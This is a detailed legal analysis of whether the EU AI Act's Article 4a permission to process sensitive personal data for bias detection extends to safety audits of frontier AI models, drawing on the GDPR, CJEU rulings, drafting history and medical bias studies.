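# Sensitive personal data in audits of frontier AI models: does the EU AI Act's bias-detection permission cover safety failures?

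## Sensitive data, bias audits and safety audits

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) forbids most use of personal data about ethnicity, health, religion, political opinions and a few similar matters. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) often want such data. To check whether a chatbot gives worse answers to one ethnic group, for example, they have to know or guess which users belong to that group. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems and models, therefore contains a narrow permission to use sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias. But testers also check the most capable models for other problems, such as whether a model would help someone build a weapon or encourage a distressed user to self-harm. How far the permission covers those tests depends on terms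 from data protection law, equality law and the AI Act itself.

### Personal data and the ban in Article 9

Article 4(1) of the GDPR, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter I*, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person can be identifiable without being named if a location, an online identifier or a set of facts about their body, finances or social background leads to one individual. The lawyer Thomas Helbing explains in *Personal Data (Article 4(1) GDPR)* that the test for identifiability considers all the means somebody is reasonably likely to use. A file with codes in place of names therefore remains personal data for whoever holds the key, while anonymous data fall outside the GDPR. A log of real chatbot conversations will often contain personal data, unlike a set of chemistry exam questions.

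Any use of personal data, even reading it, needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. The article lists six: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. A company that tests its own product will often cite legitimate interest.

Some personal data require more than a lawful basis. Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits the use of personal data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to uniquely identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The statutory term for all of these is "special categories", though they are commonly called "sensitive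 data".

Article 9(2) lists ten exceptions to the ban, from explicit consent to laws that serve a substantial public interest. ISW Legal's annotated edition, *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, explains that an organisation needs both an exception and a lawful basis. A company may have a strong legitimate interest in testing its chatbot and still be unable to sort users by religion, because legitimate interest appears in Article 6 but not in Article 9(2). Article 9(4) also lets member states add conditions for genetic, biometric and health data, so an audit that uses health data can face stricter rules in one country than in another.

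Under Article 83(5) of the GDPR, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 9.

### Sensitive data and protected attributes

EU equality directives, which member states have to turn into national law, prohibit discrimination on six grounds, known as protected attributes: age, disability, sex, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. In *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, Van Bekkum (2025) compares these with the sensitive data listed in Article 9 and finds four attributes on both lists. Disability is one of the four because it counts as health data, although Article 9 does not name it. Sex and age are protected attributes but not sensitive data.

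| Characteristic | Sensitive data under Article 9 GDPR | Protected attribute in the equality directives |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes, as health data | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | No | Yes |
| Age | No | Yes |
| Political opinions | Yes | No |
| Trade union membership | Yes | No |
| Health, apart from disability | Yes | No |
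| Genetic data | Yes | No |
| Biometric data that identify a person | Yes | No |
| Sex life | Yes | No |

A child-safety audit might compare how a chatbot behaves towards users aged 13, 16 and 30. The auditors need a lawful basis under Article 6 to handle the users' ages, but they don't need an exception under Article 9, because age is not sensitive data. If they also read real conversations in which teenagers describe an eating disorder or talk about being gay, they are handling data about health and sexual orientation, and Article 9's ban applies.

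Audits of political bias are the reverse case, because political opinions are sensitive data but the directives do not prohibit discrimination on that ground. Auditors who sort real users by party allegiance therefore still need an exception. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which Meding (2025) quotes in *It's complicated*, also prohibits discrimination on grounds such as political opinion, genetic features, language, property and birth. But the Charter mainly binds public bodies, and Meding reports a continuing debate about how far it applies between private parties, such as a chatbot company and its customers.

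### Why bias audits call for sensitive data

Leaving ethnicity out of a system may not prevent discrimination, because other facts can act as proxies for it. Van Bekkum illustrates this with a fictional case modelled on a real audit of DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students who live with their parents receive a smaller grant, which gives some of them a reason to register a false address. The agency uses an algorithm to pick out likely fraudsters based on the type of education, the student's age, and the distance between the student's address and the parents' home.

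None of the three refers to ethnicity. But if students from one ethnic group more often rent a room close to their parents, the algorithm will send inspectors to them more often, whether or not they cheat more. Distance is then a proxy, a neutral factor that carries information about ethnicity. The result may be indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people with a protected attribute at a disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate means to a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of the attribute itself, and Meding notes that under EU law it requires no intent.

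To find the proxy, the agency can calculate how strongly each factor correlates with ethnicity. It should then try to predict ethnicity from all three factors together, since factors that are weak predictors separately may be strong ones in combination. Both steps require data on the students' ethnicity. Van Bekkum argues that public statistics on ethnicity by postcode would probably not be enough, because they describe the general population and not the students who receive grants. In the real audit, the auditors had no data on the students' ethnicity and instead tested for bias against groups not defined by protected attributes. Van Bekkum accepts this for getting a first impression, but not for finding discrimination against a particular ethnic group.

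A language model responds to everything in a message, including names, spelling and dialect, so there are far more possible proxies than in a system that uses three factors, and no short list of them to check. However, auditors can write messages from invented users and compare the replies, which they cannot do with a register of real grant recipients. The need for real people's data is therefore weaker in some audits of language models than in the student-grant case, but it remains because invented users may not write the way real ones do.

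Before the AI Act, the GDPR left little room for bias audits that need real data. Organisations could ask for consent, but it is valid only if freely given, and job applicants can easily feel that they have no choice when an employer asks to use their ethnicity data. In *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination*, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered whether the law should include a new exception for such audits. They argued that an exception would let organisations test their systems for discrimination, and that consumers might trust tested systems more. But they also argued that storing people's ethnicity or religion is itself an intrusion on privacy, that databases leak, and that some firms might use auditing as a pretext to collect sensitive data for other purposes. They doubted that techniques for removing bias were mature enough to justify collecting the data. They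 report that they changed their minds repeatedly while writing, and they concluded that the choice was political. The conditions that the EU legislator later attached to the AI Act's bias-detection permission address several of these concerns.

### What the AI Act requires of frontier models

The AI Act regulates frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, as general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, contains the current definitions. A general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It poses systemic risk under the Act if it has high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training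 took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on decimal numbers. A company may try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission may add models to the class by its own decision.

The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A deployer, by contrast, uses an AI system under its own authority, as a bank does with a chatbot it has licensed. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack.

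Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models itself, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

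Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. The Code is voluntary. A provider that follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance, and one that does not must show that it complies in some other adequate way. Under the Safety and Security chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories always have to examine four risks:

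- that the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier to bring about;
- that people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model;
- that the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- that someone uses the model to manipulate large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

For each risk, the provider works out scenarios, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the provider must add safeguards and reassess the model before proceeding. The Code's examples of test methods include sets of questions and answers, adversarial testing, simulations and "human uplift studies", which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help. Signatories must normally also bring in independent external evaluators, which are organisations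 other than the model's provider or deployer.

Bias has a smaller place in this scheme. Beyond the four fixed risks, providers must list others that might be systemic, and the Code lists non-discrimination among the examples for them to consider. It also lists "discriminatory bias" as a model tendency from which systemic risk might arise. Yet a risk is systemic under the Act only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. Much weaker models stereotype people too, so a provider could argue that ordinary bias falls outside Article 55. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter leaned towards this view in a statement published with the Code, which urged the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The fixed risk closest to bias is manipulation, where the Code mentions exploitation "based on protected characteristics".

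Much of the testing for the four fixed risks involves no sensitive data. For example, a biologist who asks a model for help with a pathogen learns what the model can do but nothing about its users. Sensitive data are more likely to turn up after release, when the Code calls for providers to collect user feedback and incident reports and to analyse records of the model's inputs and outputs. The drafters foresaw that external evaluators might come across such data. Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators for their testing, on the condition, among others, that the evaluators do not intentionally use sensitive user data in violation of EU law.

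The duty to test does not lift the ban on processing sensitive data in Article 9 of the GDPR. Under Article 2(7), the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected except through two provisions, the bias-detection permission and a rule for test environments that public authorities supervise. A provider that must run an evaluation to comply with Article 55 of the AI Act can probably cite that legal obligation as its lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. But Article 55 does not mention sensitive data, and a provider that wants to use such data still needs an exception to the ban.

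### Where bias audits and safety audits overlap

A bias audit tests whether a model treats groups of people differently or serves some of them worse, for example by ranking identical CVs differently when the names suggest different ethnic origins. A safety audit tests whether a model causes or enables harm, whoever suffers it. One such test is whether the model explains how to make a nerve agent, for which the ethnicity of the person asking is irrelevant.

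Many audits are harder to classify. Suppose a chatbot overlooks 2% of suicidal crises for most users, but 8% when the user mentions being gay. This is an unequal safety failure, meaning one that is more frequent or more serious for one group of people than for another. To find it in real conversations, auditors have to sort users by sexual orientation. If the chatbot instead overlooks 5% of crises whoever is writing, there is no difference between groups to find and no reason to sort users. But the auditors are still reading what real people wrote about their mental health, so they still need an exception to the ban.

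They would look first to the exception in Article 4a of the AI Act, which covers the detection and correction of biases, including those likely to affect people's health and safety. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, inserted the article in July 2026. The AI Act does not define "bias", as Meding observes. So is an audit of the first chatbot a search for a bias, because one group fares worse, or a safety test that happens to compare groups? And can the auditors of the second chatbot, who compare no groups, rely on the exception?

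## The permission and how it changed in 2026

Both questions depend on the wording of Article 4a. Much of that wording comes from Article 10(5), the narrower rule it replaced, so it helps to know what the old rule allowed and why it was of no use for testing frontier models.

### The old rule in Article 10(5)

In the AI Act of 2024, the permission was in Article 10, which sets quality standards for the datasets that providers use to train, validate and test "high-risk" AI systems. This legal class includes systems for certain listed purposes, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and systems that serve as safety components in some regulated products. Article 10(2)(f) requires providers to examine the datasets for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Article 10(2)(g)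 requires them to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate such biases.

Article 10(5) allowed the use of sensitive data only for these two tasks. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) summarised it as letting providers of high-risk systems "exceptionally" use sensitive data, to the extent strictly necessary for the checks in Article 10(2)(f) and (g), and subject to appropriate safeguards. The opinion was issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data protection authorities sit, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions.

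The permission in Article 10(5) covered only providers of high-risk systems. A bank that licensed a credit-scoring system from another company was only a deployer, so it could not rely on the permission even if it suspected that the system disadvantaged an ethnic minority. The provider of a customer-service chatbot could not rely on it either, because such a chatbot is not normally high-risk.

The rule also could not cover a frontier model as such, because the Act classes AI systems as high-risk but not models. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A company that built a recruitment tool on a frontier model and sold it under its own name would have been the provider of a high-risk system, and could have used sensitive data to check the tool's datasets. The rule would not have allowed the developer of the underlying model to use such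 data when testing the model before release. Frontier models have their own chapter in the Act, and the evaluations that Article 55 requires are not dataset checks under Article 10.

In 2025, Van Bekkum pointed out another gap. Because Article 10(2) is about datasets, the permission did not cover biases in the model that go beyond its datasets. For example, a model tuned for the highest average accuracy may serve the majority well at the expense of a small group, even when the dataset represents both fairly. A filter added to block sexual content may also stop gay teenagers from asking for advice. Examining the training data would not reveal either problem.

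No provider could rely on Article 10(5), because the Digital Omnibus on AI replaced the permission on 27 July 2026, before Article 10 was due to apply on 2 August. So there is no record of regulators or courts applying the old rule, and anyone interpreting Article 4a has only its text, the drafting history and some commentary.

### What Article 4a permits

The text now in force, available in ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, has two paragraphs. Paragraph 1 keeps the old rule for providers of high-risk systems. They may use sensitive data for the dataset checks in Article 10(2)(f) and (g), to the extent strictly necessary, if they meet all six conditions:

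- (a) other data, including synthetic (artificially generated) or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively;
- (b) technical limits restrict re-use, and state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation, protect security and privacy;
- (c) only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, under strict and documented controls;
- (d) no other party receives the data or gains access to them;
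- (e) the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- (f) its records explain why using sensitive data was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

The conditions come on top of the GDPR and do not replace any part of it.

The permission also moved from the Act's chapter on high-risk systems to its opening chapter, so it can apply before the duties for high-risk systems, which the Digital Omnibus postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) explains in Recital 9, one of the introductory paragraphs that give the reasons for the law, that providers should be able to look for bias lawfully while they prepare.

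The new paragraph 2 is the part that matters for frontier models. It extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to "providers and deployers of other AI systems and models". It sets no threshold of size, capability or risk, so it covers providers of small translation models as well as providers of frontier models. It does not mention external evaluators.

These organisations may use sensitive data only to detect and correct possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, have a negative impact on fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Any one of these effects is enough. The EU directive that protects gay people from discrimination applies only to employment and occupation, so a chatbot that overlooks more suicidal crises among gay users may breach no equality directive. It still endangers their health, so an auditor who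 can show that the failure is a bias does not also have to show that it is illegal discrimination.

The biases need only be "possible", so an auditor doesn't have to prove that a bias exists before looking for it. But the harm that the bias would do has to be likely.

The list of harms ends with the words "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which describe feedback loops. If police patrol a district more heavily because an algorithm rates it as dangerous, they will record more offences there, and those records may raise the district's next rating. A similar loop can arise when a developer trains a new version of a language model on the old version's replies. The word "especially" means that a feedback loop strengthens the case for an audit but is not required.

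Paragraph 2 does not mention datasets. It repeats the harms in Article 10(2)(f) almost word for word but omits the cross-reference that ties paragraph 1 to training, validation and testing data. The natural reading is that auditors may look for bias wherever it appears, including in a model's replies. That would close the gap Van Bekkum identified, at least for frontier models.

Recital 9 offers some support for a narrower reading, because it provides that the extended permission should be subject to "the same limitations, conditions and safeguards" as Article 10(5), which was limited to bias in the data. But a recital cannot override the article it explains. The European Parliament and Council of the EU also justify the extension partly by biases that result from deployers' actions. Deployers seldom have access to the training data, so most could never use paragraph 2 if it covered only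 datasets.

Taken literally, Article 4a now lets the provider of a high-risk system use sensitive data for fewer kinds of checks than its customers can. The provider of a recruitment tool may use the data to check the tool's datasets, under paragraph 1. An employer that uses the tool may also check the tool's decisions, under paragraph 2. Recital 9 gives no reason for this difference, and it may be an accident of drafting. The difference matters to a frontier model provider only if that provider also sells a high-risk system.

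All the conditions and safeguards of paragraph 1 also apply to paragraph 2. So a frontier model's provider must meet the same six conditions as the provider of a recruitment tool, though it may be testing the model for thousands of uses instead of one.

Finally, paragraph 2 does not require anyone to look for bias. A company that never checks its model for bias does not breach Article 4a, whatever other duties it has. A provider therefore cannot cite paragraph 2 as the legal obligation that gives it a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. It has to find its lawful basis elsewhere, for example in its legitimate interests or in Article 55 of the AI Act.

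### From "necessary" back to "strictly necessary"

The European Commission published its draft, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025. It presented Article 4a as a way of "facilitating compliance with the data protection laws", described the amendments as technical, and carried out no impact assessment.

The draft relaxed the standard for using sensitive data from "strictly necessary" in Article 10(5) to "necessary" in draft paragraph 1. Under draft paragraph 2, paragraph 1 "may apply" to other systems and models, and to deployers, where "necessary and proportionate" and for the same purposes. Those purposes were the dataset checks in Article 10(2), so the draft would have extended the permission to providers of frontier models, but only to check their datasets. The closing words of paragraph 2, on safeguards, lacked a verb and left it unclear which conditions applied.

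The EDPB and EDPS supported the extension in principle in their response of 20 January 2026. They wrote that using sensitive data to look for bias creates risks for the people the data describes, but that undetected bias may put more people, and even society as a whole, at risk once the system is on the market. They also accepted that no list of high-risk systems can be complete, so systems outside the list can do harm too.

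The EDPB and EDPS wanted tighter limits on the permission. Exceptions to the ban on using sensitive data have to be narrow, and the draft would have opened this one to the provider and deployer of every AI system. To prevent abuse, they wanted the law to allow such use outside the high-risk class only where the risk of harm from the bias is "sufficiently serious" to justify it. They asked for strict necessity as the standard for everyone. They also asked for a clear link to the three kinds of harm in Article 10(2)(f), and for examples of the systems and models the Commission had in mind, since it had given none. They said the words "may apply" created legal uncertainty, and that if the legislator wanted to extend the duty to look for bias as well as the permission, it should say so.

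Three weeks later, the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, had a different text. Its *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 12 February, restored "strictly necessary" in paragraph 1 and replaced paragraph 2 with almost the wording that is now law, including the three kinds of harm and the sentence that rules out a duty.

The Council also changed the reasons for the extension. In its recital, the Commission had justified the extension only by the risk of discrimination, on the grounds that other AI systems and models can discriminate too, so their providers also need the permission. The Council's recital referred to biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. This change matters more to the auditor of a safety failure than the word "strictly". Under the Commission's version, an opponent could have argued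 that outside the high-risk class the permission was only for finding discrimination. That argument is very hard to sustain now that the final article and recital both mention health and safety.

The legislator dropped a sentence from the Council's recital predicting that organisations would have less reason to rely on the permission outside the high-risk class, because systems outside that class are less dangerous to people and their rights. That reasoning fits frontier models badly. They fall outside the high-risk class because they are models and not systems, and the Act has separate rules for them because of the risks they pose. Without the sentence, a regulator has one less reason to be suspicious when the provider of a frontier model relies on Article 4a. The deletion proves little more than that, because the legislator gave no reason for it.

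The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records comments from 21 member states on the February text. Finland supported the new recital, and Sweden proposed changes to the part on other systems and models. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), Parliament adopted its own amendments to the proposal on 26 March, then reached an agreement with the Council and replaced those amendments with the agreed text on 16 June. The Council adopted the agreed text on 29 June. The final version also restored "strictly" in condition (f), on record-keeping, where the February text still had only "necessary".

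The law as adopted follows most of the advice of the EDPB and EDPS:

| What the EDPB and EDPS recommended | What the final text contains |
|---|---|
| Strict necessity for everyone who relies on Article 4a | Taken up in both paragraphs |
| A link to the three kinds of harm in Article 10(2)(f) | Taken up in paragraph 2 |
| A clearer wording than "may apply", and a clear statement if the duty to look for bias is to be extended | Taken up: a direct permission, and no duty |
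| Specific examples of systems or models outside the high-risk class | Partly taken up: one example, in recital 9 |
| Use outside the high-risk class only where the risk of harm is "sufficiently serious" | Not taken up as a separate threshold |

The only example in recital 9 is of tools that assess applications for public permits or licences. According to the recital, biases in these tools can restrict people's rights or effectively exclude certain groups from public services. The example involves a system with one narrow purpose and a harm to rights. The recital has no example of a general-purpose model or of a bias that endangers health or safety.

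The legislator's most important departure from the advice was to omit the seriousness threshold. Article 4a requires that a bias be likely to affect health, safety or rights, but not that the effect be serious. If a chatbot gave slightly less complete advice on treating a cold when users wrote in a dialect associated with an ethnic minority, that might satisfy the words "likely to affect the health and safety of persons", but it would probably not have been "sufficiently serious" under the advised threshold.

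Yet the seriousness of the suspected bias may still matter. The permission is for exceptional use, and EU law requires any interference with the right to data protection to be proportionate, even though the words "and proportionate" in the Commission's draft were removed. The authorities that asked for the threshold will also be among those supervising the use of Article 4a. An auditor who wants to examine the religion or health of thousands of users would be wise to explain why the suspected bias is serious enough to justify it.

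### How the permission fits into the GDPR

Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR allows the use of sensitive data when necessary for reasons of substantial public interest, on the basis of EU or national law. That law must be proportionate to its aim, respect the essence of the right to data protection, and contain suitable and specific safeguards. A company therefore needs a law that authorises its use of the data, even if its project serves the public.

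Article 4a is such a law. In recital 9, the European Parliament and Council of the EU state that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from the adverse effects of biases, "including discrimination". They conclude that the same public interest exists where harmful biases result from what deployers do or arise in other AI systems and models. The six conditions are meant to provide the safeguards that Article 9(2)(g) requires. An organisation that meets them and has a lawful basis under Article 6 does not need people's explicit consent or any other exception from the ban.

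Recital 9 calls the permission a "legal basis", which is a little confusing because lawyers often use that term for the lawful bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. The recital links the permission only to GDPR Article 9(2)(g) and to the matching provisions for EU institutions and for police and criminal justice authorities. The safer reading is that Article 4a lifts the ban on using sensitive data but leaves the Article 6 requirements unchanged. The EDPB and EDPS had insisted that all the conditions of the GDPR apply in full to anyone who relies on the permission.

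The legislator recognised a public interest in finding and correcting bias. Recital 9 contains no similar finding about safety testing in general, such as checking whether a chatbot misses suicidal crises among all its users alike. Article 9(2)(g) requires a law that authorises the use of sensitive data, and Article 4a authorises it only for bias detection and correction. Since exceptions to the ban must be narrow, a court is unlikely to extend this one to a safety audit, even if the audit is just as valuable to the public. The auditor would have to show that the failure is a bias, a word the Act does not define.

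### The joint guidelines

Official guidance could settle some of these points. The EDPB announced at its *109th Plenary meeting* that it was working with the Commission's AI Office on joint guidelines about the AI Act and EU data protection law. The expected date has slipped several times. In November 2025, EDPS head Wojciech Wiewiórowski expected the guidelines in early 2026, according to *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year* (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025). By January, the expected date was "later this year". In June, Roccia wrote in *A view from Brussels* that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year.

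As of early December 2026, the EDPB and the Commission do not appear to have published even a draft of the joint guidelines. At its September plenary, the EDPB adopted guidelines on fines and on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but its announcement did not mention the AI Act. Pliauškaitė's November review of EU digital policy in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* does not mention the joint guidelines either.

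The little that is public about the guidelines' content comes from a conference in Dublin. Roccia reports that Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, said there that the guidelines would cover bias detection, among other subjects, and include concrete examples. Stephan Geering, a privacy officer at the education technology company Blackboard, said of the new permission that "the balance isn't quite right yet". Roccia does not report whether he found it too strict or too loose.

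A public consultation is to follow the draft, so final guidelines look very unlikely before 2027. Until then, people who plan audits have to interpret Article 4a for themselves. National data protection authorities are the most likely to check their interpretation. The EDPB and EDPS consider these authorities primarily responsible for supervising the use of sensitive data under the article, but the authorities may not all interpret it the same way.

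## Finding out whether an audit uses sensitive personal data

An audit that uses no sensitive data doesn't need Article 4a's exception to the ban, so its planners should examine their test material before they study the permission. The material contains sensitive data if it reveals something on Article 9's list about an identifiable real person. This applies whatever the audit is for, so a safety audit may use a great deal of sensitive data and a bias audit may use none.

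Auditors can easily misjudge what their material reveals, because data can be sensitive without stating anything sensitive.

### Inferred data and mixed datasets

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of the GDPR binds national courts, has read Article 9 broadly in three judgments since 2022.

The CJEU's *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded organisations, among others, to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of any spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can deduce a man's sexual orientation from the name of his male partner.

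Data are sensitive under Article 9 if somebody can work out sensitive information from them by comparison or deduction. The article bans the use of data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions and data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. "Concerning" seems to require a more direct link, which was an argument for leaving data that reveal such information only indirectly outside the article. The CJEU rejected the distinction, partly because it would weaken the protection that the article exists to provide.

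In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), the CJEU (2024) applied this test to a German pharmacist who sold medicines on Amazon. Customers entered their name, a delivery address and details of the medicine. Because the medicines needed no prescription, customers might have been buying them for somebody else, so the German court asked whether the orders were still health data. The CJEU held that they were, because it is enough that the customer will probably take the medicine. If the order points to another identifiable person, such as a relative who receives the parcel at home, it can reveal that person's health instead.

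A rival pharmacist had brought the case, and the CJEU held that national law may allow competitors to sue over breaches of the GDPR. In countries with such laws, if an AI company misclassifies its test data, a competitor may sue before a regulator acts.

The CJEU's 2023 judgment on Meta (C-252/21) concerned data that Facebook collects about its users' visits to other websites and apps and links to their accounts. Visits to some sites, such as a dating site for gay men, can reveal sensitive information. The court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company is trying to find it out. It also held that if a company collects a dataset as a whole and cannot separate sensitive from ordinary items at the time of collection, Article 9's ban covers the entire dataset as soon as it contains one sensitive item.

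Auditors often guess attributes that they do not know. For example, an auditor who wants to find out whether a chatbot gives worse answers to users of Turkish origin might sort real accounts by surname. The auditor is then inferring the ethnic origin of identifiable people, and the results are sensitive data under Article 9 of the GDPR. This applies even when the guess is wrong, as it could be for a user who acquired a Turkish surname by marriage. Papageorgiou argues in *Proxy Fairness under the GDPR and the AI ACT* that both the guessed attributes and the proxies used to guess them may count as sensitive when auditors use them to test for bias.

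It is less clear whether a list of names is sensitive before anyone uses it to guess ethnicity or religion. If names were sensitive just because they could reveal ethnic origin, nearly every customer register in Europe would fall under Article 9. None of the three judgments went that far. Each involved a further fact about the person, such as a partner, a medicine or a visit to a website. A cautious auditor will treat the names in a log as sensitive once the audit uses them to infer ethnicity or religion, if not earlier.

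Health is often easier to infer from a chat than ethnicity is from a name. A user who asks how to taper off an antidepressant has linked a medicine to an account, much as the pharmacy's customers did. A question about the user's mother may reveal her health if somebody could identify her. But people also ask chatbots about medicines for homework or out of curiosity, so a question is weaker evidence of illness than a purchase. The CJEU has not said how low the probability can be before data stop being health data. Many messages require no inference because the user names the diagnosis.

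Most audits draw on five kinds of test material:

| Test material | Does Article 9 apply? |
|---|---|
| Invented personas and synthetic prompts | Normally not, because they describe nobody real |
| Public benchmarks built from real people's texts | Yes, if a text reveals sensitive information about someone identifiable |
| Logs of real users' conversations | Almost always, unless the logs are truly anonymous |
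| Memorised text extracted in a leak test | Yes, once an output reveals sensitive information about a real, identifiable person |
| Data on participants in experiments | Yes, if researchers record sensitive facts or participants disclose them |

### Invented personas and synthetic prompts

In a persona test, auditors write several versions of a request that differ only in who seems to be asking or whom the request is about. They may state an attribute outright ("I am a Muslim woman") or imply it through a name or a dialect. They send each version to the model many times, because replies also vary by chance, and check whether the replies differ more between personas than chance would explain.

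Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on medical advice and published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency-department cases, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an account by Mount Sinai, the New York institution where several of the researchers work. Each case was repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds and the same clinical details. The researchers collected more than 1.7 million recommendations on urgency, further tests, treatment and mental health evaluation, or about six for every combination of model, case and background.

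The patient's background changed the advice. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often told low-income patients that they needed no further tests. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients, without clinical justification. UCSF's summary of the study, *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, adds that changing the prompt reduced the bias in 67% of cases for one of the models, GPT-4o.

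The researchers made up the backgrounds, so the test produced findings about sexual orientation without using data on anybody's sexual orientation. Ireland's Data Protection Commission notes in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) that personal data must concern a living person. An invented gay patient is not a living person, so Article 9 does not apply to his description.

The medical cases need a separate check. AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half of the 1,000 cases were real and half synthetic. A real case falls outside the GDPR if nobody can reasonably trace it to the patient. But if a rare injury, a date and the name of a hospital are enough to identify the patient, the case is already health data before the researchers add any invented background.

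Auditors can avoid this problem by writing the cases themselves. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, built 100 synthetic emergency cases from established diagnostic frameworks. They tested each case in a neutral form and with 33 descriptions of the patient's background. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) also used simulated clinic cases in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*.

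Published cases are another option. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of Chinese models, used 19 cases from NEJM Healer, a resource of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had 32 versions, covering every combination of two values each for sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. The test ran each version 25 times.

Synthetic test data can still contain information about real people. An auditor may base a persona on an actual user and change only the name, leaving a job, a town and an illness that colleagues would recognise. A program that generates artificial patients from hospital records may reproduce parts of a record. Auditors should therefore find out how the data was made before they rely on the label "synthetic". The strict necessity test covers whether a persona test finds enough of a model's bias to make real data unnecessary.

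### Public benchmarks built from real people's texts

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items used to compare models. Many consist of exam questions or programming tasks and contain no personal data, but others contain forum posts, court judgments or real chats. An auditor who downloads such a set stores personal data if the texts still identify their authors or anyone they mention. Removing usernames may not make the texts anonymous, because people can often find the original post by searching for a single sentence from it.

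The ban still applies to text that anyone can read. Article 9(2)(e) of the GDPR exempts data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the CJEU interprets this exception strictly. The person must have chosen, explicitly and in advance, to let an unlimited number of people see the data. Someone who compiles a benchmark from thousands of posts will rarely know which privacy settings each author chose. The exception also applies only to data that people publish about themselves. A man who writes about his depression on an open blog has probably made that fact public, but he cannot do the same for his sister's depression.

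The EDPB addressed a similar problem in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, which it adopted for public consultation in July 2026. The ban applies to companies that scrape sensitive data from the web to train a model, but the EDPB allows some leeway for sensitive data that a company collects only incidentally, despite technical and organisational measures to keep it out. It refers to *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a CJEU judgment about removing links from search results, which held that a search engine operator's duties depend on its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Whether that reasoning applies has to be decided case by case.

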